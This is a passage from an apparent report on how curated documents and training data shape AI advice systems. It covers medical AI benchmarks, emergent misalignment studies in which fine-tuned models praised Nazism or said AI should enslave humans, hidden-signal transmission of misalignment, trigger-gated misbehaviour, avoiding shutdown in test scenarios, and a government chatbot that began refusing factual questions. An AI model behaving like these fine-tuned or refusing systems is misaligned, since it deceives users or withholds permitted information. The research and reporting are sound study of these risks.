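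On a broader set of 3,200 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the recommendations 83.1% of the time without documents and 96.2% with the relevant excerpt. All seven models did worse with the full entry than with the excerpt, probably because a full entry also covers other kinds of patient. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to pick up to five entries by title, it found the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of diagnosis questions, where the symptoms could fit many conditions. In the invented service, a user who asks why they "crash" two days after swimming, without mentioning long COVID, might not get the guidance on relapse even though it is in the corpus.

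### Matching Cochrane's conclusions

A model given the right studies must still draw a sound conclusion from them. The benchmark by Polzak and colleagues tests this step alone by supplying the studies, so the model doesn't have to search for them. The best of 24 models matched 62.4% of Cochrane's conclusions.

The benchmark has 284 questions, each about whether a treatment raises or lowers an outcome. A model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". Models were more accurate when the reviewers had given the evidence a higher GRADE certainty, and less accurate when the studies were longer. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse.

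The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because they had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles. They had abstracts for the rest, although annotators checked that the texts contained enough figures to answer each question. Agreement with Cochrane is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. For example, a model's answer that differed from Cochrane's review of exercise for ME/CFS might match NICE's position.

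All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. Bergamaschi and colleagues' newer results suggest that recent models can apply a clearly written recommendation well, but this is easier than weighing conflicting trials. For now, it seems sensible for a corpus to include good reviews and guidelines as well as the trials behind them, so that the model doesn't have to do all the synthesis.

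### Two tests of commercial services

Two studies published in 2026 compared commercial medical services with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models on 12 June 2026. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, introduced a set of questions called Real-POCQi.

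| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Medical services | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions | 100 from clinicians using a GPT service at the hospital NYU Langone | 620 from physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 clinicians, three per answer | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
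| Method | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Result | General models 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24, UpToDate 3.17 | OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 to 39 percentage points |

In both studies, raters did not know which system had written an answer.

The *Nature Medicine* study also used two public benchmarks, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores. On 500 exam questions from MedQA, the general models scored 90.2% to 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap between OpenEvidence and the weakest general model was three questions. The gap was much larger on 500 prompts from HealthBench, where the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100, OpenEvidence 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3.

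The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies, sets out the main objections. OpenAI created HealthBench, and its own model came first. Versions of the three general models also graded the HealthBench answers. The public questions might have been in any model's training data. In response, the researchers added the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the medical services, but they agreed poorly on individual answers, with a reliability of 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, which the researchers interpreted as a weakness in communication, not knowledge.

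In Real-POCQi, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, with the rest tied. Its lead in accuracy was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, but still clear. Its largest lead was in source quality, even though physicians in the main analysis saw only the text of each answer, without citations. They may have been rating how authoritative the answers sounded. When other physicians saw the citations too, that lead grew from 39 to 59 points, though citation style may also have revealed which system wrote the answer.

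Feng and colleagues suggest several explanations for the conflicting results. Clinicians may take different questions to OpenEvidence than to a hospital chatbot, and each set of questions came from users of the kind of system that won. But the origin of the questions can't fully explain the conflict, because OpenEvidence also came first when physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated answers to 187 HealthBench questions. The two studies' results therefore conflict even on questions from the same benchmark. The grading method may be responsible, since HealthBench normally scores answers against a fixed list of points, and a physician comparing two answers can reward things the list omits. The systems had also changed between the tests.

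### Interests on both sides

Spichak (2026) reports the dispute that followed in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. OpenEvidence accused the *Nature Medicine* researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws", and demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company says the researchers had asked to use its system to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stands by the study and disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and institution require. UpToDate criticised the study for its small sample, which others can't reproduce, and for lacking a rigorous standard for correct answers.

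The journal received the study on 1 December 2025, but this doesn't settle the matter without a date for the alleged request. In any case, the researchers have a visible interest. According to TechTarget, they suggest that hospitals develop their own language models, and their hospital already runs a GPT service, which supplied the questions. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want to see all the questions, and the researchers released only a sample.

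OpenEvidence's interest in Real-POCQi is larger, and the preprint discloses it. The company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and they may not be typical. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They specified the analysis in advance, and the statistician didn't know which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so critics can have other physicians grade the same answers, but it is harder to check how the company selected the questions.

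Neither study shows whether OpenEvidence's choice of sources helps. The services differ from the general models in underlying model, search method, instructions and writing style, and the companies don't publish most of these details. The general models could also search the web, so both sides used retrieval. Both studies predate EvidenceGrade, and OpenEvidence has since released newer models. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that one of them scored 100% on MedQA in September. OpenEvidence could test its corpus fairly easily by running one of its models with its own sources and then with a different collection.

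### The missing experiment

A decisive test would keep the model, instructions and retriever the same and change only the rule for admitting documents. In the invented exercise corpus, a search found 5,000 documents and screening admitted 190. The researchers could compare the following:

| Corpus | How to build it | What a comparison with the screened corpus would show |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | The 190 documents admitted under the protocol | |
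| Experts' choice | 190 of the 5,000, picked by specialists without written criteria | Whether a protocol gives better results than expert judgement |
| Unscreened | All 5,000 | Whether screening helps at all |
| None | No documents | Whether retrieval helps at all |

The comparison with the specialists' selection matters most, because a curator without a protocol would probably ask a specialist. The two corpora must be the same size, or any difference in the advice could come from one having fewer documents to search. Several teams should apply the protocol independently, and several specialists should make their own selections. With only one corpus of each kind, an unusually good specialist or a careless screening team could determine the result.

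The questions should come from patients and clinicians who have not seen any of the corpora, and should cover every class of question in the protocol. The correct answers can't come from a document that only one corpus contains, because that would favor that corpus. Specialists could instead compare pairs of answers without knowing which corpus produced them. Another solution is to build the corpora from documents published before a certain date, then check the advice against trials published later. This resembles Antman's comparison of expert recommendations with the trial evidence, but it requires a model whose training data ends before those trials appeared.

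The researchers should preregister the questions, the main outcome and the analysis before anyone runs the system. The share of comparisons that the screened corpus wins would be a practical main outcome. Ignoring ties, the test would need about 85 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 65%, and about 350 to have the same chance of detecting a rate of 57.5%. Harmful advice matters more to users but is harder to measure because it is rare. If 4% of answers were harmful with one corpus and 2% with another, detecting the difference would take more than 1,000 answers from each. The researchers could add questions where bad advice is dangerous, such as when to exercise after a relapse, and report those results separately.

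People should do the grading. In Feng and colleagues' study, AI judges generally agreed with physicians about which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5's rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians' (−0.20), partly because it favoured its own answers. Human grading is feasible on this scale. If three specialists each compared answers to 350 questions, they would make 1,050 comparisons. This would take about 37 hours in total at the Real-POCQi physicians' median time per comparison, or about 85 hours at their mean time, which a few very long sessions may have inflated.

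The researchers should include one of the strongest current models, because Kim and colleagues' results suggest such a model would benefit least. They should also record which required facts each corpus contains and which ones the system retrieves. If the screened corpus and the experts' choice led to equally good advice, a protocol could still be worth following because it lets outsiders check the selection, but curators could not claim that it makes the advice more accurate.

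In law, the researchers could grade some answers against court decisions published after the cut-off date. Documents may well have a large effect on legal answers, since a repealed statute or one from another country resembles the outdated and foreign guidelines in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study. Personal finance advice would be harder to grade. Questions about tax limits have correct answers, but for a question such as whether to pay off a mortgage early, graders could judge only whether the advice gets the facts right and covers the main considerations.

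## Applying the standards to fine-tuning data and measuring the effect on values

A curator can also turn selected documents into fine-tuning examples and train a model on them. The curator can still follow most of the reviewers' steps, such as writing a protocol, having two people screen the documents, and declaring interests. But training can change how a model behaves on subjects the documents never mention, so checking the documents reveals less about the model's answers.

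### What changes when documents train the model

Suppose the invented health service turns the 190 documents in its exercise corpus into 2,000 questions with ideal answers, then fine-tunes a model on them. Training on each example slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the ideal answer more likely. Different examples adjust the same weights, so it is hard to trace a sentence the model writes back to the example that produced it.

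| | Retrieval corpus | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an answer | Logs show which passages the model received | No citation leads back to an example |
| Showing a grade | Software can print it beside the citation | The example itself has to express the uncertainty |
| Removing a document | Takes effect at the next answer | Requires retraining, or unlearning, which is unreliable |
| Reach | Mainly questions for which the system retrieves the document | Potentially every answer, on any subject |
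| Records needed | Document, version and reason for admission | The same, plus who or what wrote each example and which model it trained |

Writers could cite the same guideline for fine-tuning examples that give different advice. If a guideline advises clinicians to consider a gentle programme, the writer could make the ideal answer "start gently", "ask your doctor first" or "wait until you are stable". Screening the guideline wouldn't show which answer the model will learn, so two people should check each example against its source, as they would check a document against the inclusion criteria.

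### How selection conveys values

A set of accurate documents can still favour some values over others. The table shows how this could happen in the invented corpus.

| Choice | One selection | Another selection | How the advice could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes count as benefits | Trials that measured fitness | Trials that counted days without a relapse | Whether getting fitter is worth the risk of a setback |
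| Whose experience counts as evidence | Trials only | Trials and patient surveys | Whether a patient's report of harm is a warning or an anecdote |
| Which populations researchers studied | People who could travel to a clinic | People who rarely leave home as well | Whose condition the answer treats as normal |
| How the examples model caution | Every question gets an exercise plan | Many questions get a referral to a doctor | How much risk users may choose for themselves |

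Grading the evidence doesn't settle which outcomes and populations a review should consider. High-certainty evidence that a programme improves fitness doesn't show that fitness matters more to patients than avoiding relapses. The choice of population can be just as contentious, as in the ME/CFS dispute over trials that used older diagnostic criteria. The protocol should list the outcomes and populations in advance and name the people who chose them.

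Caution also has drawbacks. A model that sends everyone to a doctor protects a user with chest pain but does little for someone who has already waited months for an appointment. When a system uses a retrieval corpus, its instructions largely determine how cautious the answers are. In fine-tuning data, each ideal answer demonstrates when to help, warn or refuse, so the people writing the examples need a written rule for this.

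### Values-targeted fine-tuning

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) shows that a very small dataset can change the values a model expresses. Working with GPT-3 at OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down how the model should behave in each. For example, it should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of appearance. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and ten targeted categories where the model had done badly. The writing guidelines excluded personal experience and anecdotes.

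They fine-tuned models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on these examples. To test whether good writing alone improved the answers, they also trained control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The values-targeted models got significantly better ratings in every category, and the effect grew with model size. On most tests of ability, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's.

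The researchers selected data by result, adding examples where the model's answers fell short. To limit the resulting bias, they used one set of questions to improve the dataset and another for the final test. A curator of fine-tuning data could do the same, since one can hardly train for a particular behaviour without looking at it.

The ratings measured how well the answers agreed with the positions the researchers had written, not whether those positions were right. Solaiman and Dennison based the positions on US and international human rights law and acknowledge that they reflect one cultural lens. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators also matter in this approach. Outsiders can't check most of the dataset because OpenAI's data policy kept the 70 broad questions and their answers private.

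Training also had unintended effects, which a test limited to the intended changes would have missed. The researchers looked at which words the models most often used to describe social groups. Some derogatory words were no longer among them, but new stereotypes replaced them. The largest model's top word for Muslims became "heterosexual", and the models now associated Jewish people with intelligence.

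### Effects outside the subject of the training data

Unintended effects can be much worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no explanation. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. These included praise for Nazi ideology, violent advice, and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

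Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content. If they are right, whether an answer is harmful to train on can depend on the question before it, so screeners need to read the two together.

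Advice data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues describe experiments by other teams in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Subtly harmful advice on medicine and law also caused emergent misalignment. But these datasets were deliberately bad, and most were at least partly written by models. The experiments don't show what a few mistaken examples among 2,000 sound ones would do. One team used incorrect text written by people, and its models also became broadly misaligned, but the effect was closely tied to incoherent answers.

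Ordinary safety tests may miss the problem. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, and researchers could train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared. Misaligned answers were more common when the test questions were formatted like the training examples, so a curator should include some questions in that format.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. Before and after training, they tested each model on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), leaving out items on the subject of the training data. The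 control models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not the questions or fine-tuning itself.

Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. A single safety score could therefore stay level while sycophancy rose and another misaligned behaviour fell. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between models may be due to chance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found uneven effects across questions, and predicted some of the variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This suggests that a dataset tested on one model needs testing again on another.

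Refusals can make a model look better than it is. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as good behaviour when a question invites dangerous content, but exclude them when measuring sycophancy, because a refusal leaves no answer to judge. Suppose the health service's model answers 80 of 100 questions and flatters the user in 16 of those answers. After training on more cautious examples, it answers only 40 and flatters the user in eight. The number of flattering answers has halved, but they still make up 20% of the answers given.

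| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers per 100 questions | 16% | 8% |
| Flattering answers among those given | 16/80 = 20% | 8/40 = 20% |

The second row shows that when the model answers, it flatters just as often as it did before training, but it answers less often. This is why the first row suggests that training halved the problem.

### Adding and removing training text

Developers can also try to shape behaviour earlier, through the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, which affected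 about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added made-up documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

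| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement carried over to scenarios without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had become less consistent, since random choice would give 50%. The other scenarios showed no rise.

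Some of the benefit remained after all four models had the same further training in following instructions and safety. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to train away. Adding the good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

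These experiments concern how models behave as AI systems, not the health advice they give, but they do show why the reviewers' rule against selecting by result needs adapting for training data. The filter removed text partly because it portrayed intelligent machines negatively, including science fiction villains such as HAL 9000. A reviewer could never exclude a study for being negative, but someone training a model to behave in a certain way has to choose examples of that behaviour. The protocol can deal with this by stating the target behaviour separately from the criteria for factual evidence, so that nobody can justify dropping a trial that found harm because they want the model to sound reassuring.

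Removing documents on a subject doesn't necessarily remove the related ability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model designed for anyone to download, after cutting cyberattack material from its training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at hacking although no one had trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. The company removed both but kept general coding tasks.

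Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts with its own test, in which a model has to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, the released model 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score by only about a tenth, probably because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill. By the same logic, deleting every document that recommends exercise wouldn't stop a model from recommending it.

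Few developers publish such a comparison with and without a filter, but curators should. They should also measure how much less useful the filter makes the model for legitimate users. For Moonshot's filter, that would mean testing how well each version of the model helps programmers fix security flaws.

Filtering may have a longer-lasting effect if it is applied to pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models with filtered pretraining data withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training, on 300 million tokens, meant to undo the safeguard. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. A curator who fine-tunes an existing model can't filter its pretraining data, because someone else has already chosen it.

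### Shifting opinions without training

Retrieved documents can also change the positions a model takes, even though its weights stay the same. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. The researchers added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered from the top five results. Another model labelled each answer as supporting the proposition (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels.

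| One-sided documents as a share of debate documents on the topic | Score when they support the proposition | Score when they oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Without the added documents, the score was +0.043, which means nine more supporting than opposing answers out of 210. A score of +0.373 means 78 more. The added documents made up less than a fifth of the debate documents on each topic, but on average they filled 1.7 of the five places in the prompt. Four models from other companies also shifted in the expected direction, though one shifted much less than the rest when the documents opposed the proposition.

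The researchers then tried a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. At the highest share, this cut the scores to +0.153 and +0.038. Adding an instruction to weigh both sides lowered them to +0.024 and +0.019. The instruction alone left them at +0.256 and −0.291, so the choice of documents had far more effect than the instruction.

A quota seems reasonable for questions on which people disagree about values, such as whether to legalise something, but it is a poor fit for questions of fact. If nine sound trials found that a programme causes relapses and one weak trial didn't, giving both sides equal space would mislead patients. A quota also selects documents by their conclusions, so the protocol should specify which types of question the quota covers and use grading for the rest.

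News articles show a subtler version of the problem. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, wrote 1,907 questions about US politics and gave models three articles for each, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They broke the content into about 71,400 single facts and labelled about 5,200 (7%) as slanted, meaning that including them could sway readers even if they were true. When eight models answered 500 of the questions, 8% to 12% of the facts in their answers were slanted, so the models weren't filtering them out. Newer and larger models did no better overall. In the main test, models repeated slanted facts from the right slightly more often than those from the centre, but the gap for each model could be due to chance.

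Attempts to make the answers neutral mostly made them less informative. For one model, Qwen2-7B, a short neutrality instruction lowered the slanted share from 10.0% to 6.7%, but it also lowered coverage of the unslanted information from 54.0% to 42.8%. Training the same model to prefer less slanted answers lowered the slanted share to 2.4% and the coverage to 20.6%. A curator who measures only bias could therefore mistake a loss of information for an improvement in fairness.

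There is less evidence on moral questions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that stated beliefs and behaviour shifted as models read, researched or debated. The tests included moral dilemmas and reading about conservative and progressive figures. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that arguments against a model's initial position on a political claim could reverse that position. Debating with a model differs from giving it retrieved passages, but in both cases text in the prompt changed the answer without any training.

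### Why approving every document is not enough

Screening documents one at a time doesn't show what effect the whole set will have. In Yang, Dong and colleagues' experiment, two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after settling disagreements, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources. The added documents together still shifted the answers, even though a curator who checked only for accuracy would have had no reason to reject any of those 252.

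Training data can pass on a tendency that no reader could find in it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

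They repeated this with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, this time also removing 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect (8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls), even after the researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

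The effect occurred only when both models came from the same or a closely matched base model. It disappeared when the numbers were in the prompt instead of the training data, so this risk doesn't seem to affect retrieval. It does matter when a curator uses a model to turn documents into fine-tuning examples, which is a natural way to produce 2,000 of them. The records should name the model and version that wrote each example. Using a model from a different family than the one being trained may also be safer.

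Curators should still screen individual documents, because this catches errors that later tests might miss. They also need to examine the set as a whole, for instance by counting the documents that cover each outcome, population and position. They then need to test the system trained on it.

### A comparison test for values

No published test seems to cover the values in a curated advice corpus, but curators could build one from the methods above. They would give a system one corpus or training set, then another, and compare its answers. The invented health service might use the test to find out how adding patient surveys to a corpus of trials and guidelines changes the system's answers.

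The service first writes 100 questions that facts alone can't settle and deposits them with its protocol before anyone sees an answer. It keeps these questions separate from those used to improve the system.

| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | "I'm fitter but I relapse more often. Is the programme working?" |
| Experience | "My support group says exercise harmed them. My doctor says it's safe. Whom should I believe?" |
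| Populations | "I'm in bed most of the day. Does this advice apply to me?" |
| Caution | "I know I might relapse, but I want to run a race in May. Will you help me plan?" |
| Other subjects | "My employer wants me back full time. Should I agree?" |

**2. Only the documents change,** as in a test of accuracy. For a training set, the service also tests the original model and a control trained on the same questions with plain, factual answers. It trains each version several times because two runs on the same data can give different results.

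**3. Software hides the source.** It removes citations and other clues, then shows the answers in each pair in random order. Raters record whether the answers differ and, if so, which one encourages more risk, gives more weight to patients' reports or defers more to doctors. They don't choose the better answer, because that would measure their own values. The service should recruit raters who disagree about exercise and check whether both groups describe the differences in the same way.

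**4. Measuring the noise.** A model can give different answers to the same question, so the raters also compare pairs of answers from the same corpus. If they see a difference in 25 of 100 such pairs and in 60 of 100 pairs from different corpora, the documents probably changed many of the answers. If answers from the corpus without surveys encourage more risk in 40 of those 60 differing pairs and less in 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

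**5. Publishing the differences.** The service publishes every question and answer, the ratings, and the number of refusals, because an average alone could hide strong shifts in opposite directions. In a summary, it might report that adding patient surveys made answers about running more cautious, left answers about swimming unchanged, and raised refusals from 5% to 10%.

The test shows how a selection changes the advice, but not which version is right. It also can't reveal values that both corpora share. If neither contains studies of bedbound people, the answers may agree and still suit those users badly. It helps a little to also test the model without any documents, or with a corpus chosen by someone with a different outlook.

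The method needs little adapting for law and personal finance, since it doesn't depend on clinical trials and much of the evidence behind it comes from politics and public policy. A curator of housing advice could fine-tune one model on a corpus that includes commentary from landlords' lawyers and another on a corpus that includes commentary from tenants' lawyers, then ask both models whether a tenant should take a dispute to court or settle. For personal finance, the curator might ask whether to pay off a mortgage early, help a relative with debts or accept a lower return from an ethical fund. If the training examples come from firms that sell investments, raters could look for answers in which a larger balance is the only benefit that counts.

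## Deciding who curates and who can overrule them

Even if a comparison test shows that one set of documents makes a system's advice more cautious than another, someone still has to choose between them. The reviewers' rules limit how a curator makes that choice, but they don't specify who should be the curator or who can overrule the curator's mistakes.

### The candidates

Six kinds of body could plausibly curate the sources behind AI advice. Nobody seems to have compared them in this role, so the entries below are judgements based on how each behaves in similar work.

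| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI system | Strong on search and testing, weaker on each subject | Weak if it sells advertising or has products to promote | To customers, investors and regulators | Very fast, but outsiders may not notice the change |
| Institution that deploys it, such as a hospital | Knows its users and the local rules | Mixed, since some advice costs it money | To its users, and often to inspectors and courts | Fast |
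| Professional or Cochrane-like body | Strongest on appraising evidence | Fairly strong on money, weaker on professional loyalties | Mostly to members and funders | Slow |
| Government | Holds the law, the statistics and many specialists | Weak where ministers have taken a position | To voters, legislatures and courts | Fast if ministers want it, slow if they don't |
| Open community, such as Wikipedia's editors | Uneven | No single owner, but organised groups can join | Everything is public, but nobody is answerable in law | Fast for plain errors, slow for disputes |
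| Panel of the public | Weak on methods, strong on what matters to people | Strong if the organisers choose members by lot | Weak once the panel disbands | Slow, because someone has to reconvene it |

Unlike the other candidates, developers have the advantage of being able to adjust the documents, search, instructions and model together. Usually only the developer can fix a search that returns the wrong passages. But this control also lets developers make quick changes for commercial reasons. Disclosure forms reveal those reasons but don't give anyone outside the company a say in the changes.

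The argument for letting the deploying institution curate is that it has to live with the results. If a patient of the invented health service starts jogging on advice drawn from its corpus and relapses, the service treats the relapse and may face the complaint. It also knows things that a national body doesn't, such as whether a nearby long COVID clinic is taking patients. But its own interests could bias its choice of sources, since it may have empty places to fill on a rehabilitation programme or want to keep people out of expensive clinics. Small institutions will also struggle to find two trained screeners.

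Professional bodies would need to learn the least because they already have trained reviewers, written methods and conflict-of-interest rules. But they are slow, and few outsiders can overrule them. When Cochrane rejected its advisory group's advice on the ME/CFS review, the advisers had no further recourse.

### America.gov

Governments also have a good claim to curate. They write the rules on benefits and tax, they collect the statistics, and voters can remove them. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that relies on this claim. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources. Users can ask about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines without an account, and the government plans to let them complete applications and renewals there from 2027. The site's own description calls it politically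 neutral and rules out campaign or party information.

Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped power President Trump's chatbot, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led the work for the administration.

The official sources contradicted the president on many subjects. When the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump touts America.gov*, asked about human causes of climate change, the chatbot cited federal pages that attribute recent warming largely to greenhouse gas emissions. The chatbot also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump has tried to replace. When Legum asked about Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Joe Biden, it gave a figure of 139 farm bankruptcies under the relevant chapter of the law in 2023. These answers are the best evidence for a government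 corpus, because statistical agencies and archives had produced the underlying documents through their own routines, often years earlier, and the documents didn't change when the president contradicted them.

The chatbot then began refusing some of the same questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) and *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (AFP, The Straits Times, 2026) add details about the sequence of events.

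| When | What reporters received |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 29 September, morning | Legum: official data showing that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025 |
| Tuesday, while Trump was still speaking at the launch | Associated Press: refusals on the 2020 election, which the chatbot had answered earlier, and on Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions |
| Tuesday afternoon | Legum: a refusal on grocery prices |
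| Tuesday evening | Legum: answers to this kind of question again |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 am | Lotz: refusals on the 2020 election, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace |
| Wednesday, no time given | The Straits Times: a refusal on voter fraud in 2020, but an answer contradicting Trump on inflation |
| Wednesday, late afternoon | Lotz: answers much like the first ones |

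Users also got different responses on the same day. Lotz and an editor in New Jersey received refusals on Wednesday, while a colleague in Arkansas asked who won in 2020 and got the electoral vote count. Another colleague, in Florida, found that the response sometimes depended on how he framed the question.

### Why the answers changed

All of that is on record, much of it in screenshots, but the cause is not. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating America.gov to provide accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration, which Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails, did not immediately respond.

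Someone in the administration may have ordered the refusals, and the timing fits. Legum's subtitle states that the chatbot "was censored", but Legum's evidence is the change itself. But a censor would presumably have blocked the answer on inflation too, and would not have let the original answers return within about a day.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. An election question may be so close to what the model treats as "too political" that it answers only some of the time, by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

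Chance alone seems unlikely to explain Tuesday morning's answers, but the pattern is only suggestive. If the chatbot had refused the election question half the time from the start, five reporters asking once each would all have received an answer only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). That calculation assumes the answers were independent, but if the chatbot was reusing stored answers, all five reporters might have seen the same one. Reporters who got a refusal at launch would also have had less of a story to write.

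More than one explanation may be true. An official or engineer may have tightened the chatbot's existing instruction to avoid politics, either for partisan reasons or just to keep it on task, and the two models may then have applied it erratically. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that chance could explain the results but that the guardrails might also be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants.

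Whichever explanation is right, the documents probably didn't cause the refusals, because the first answers came back so quickly. The refusals came from the instructions, the models or the software around them. A body with full authority over the documents could not have prevented them if somebody else controlled the instructions. Any power to overrule a curator therefore has to cover the rules on refusals as well as the list of documents. The operator should publish those rules with a dated record of each change, which would have quickly settled the argument about America.gov.

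### Health answers under one secretary

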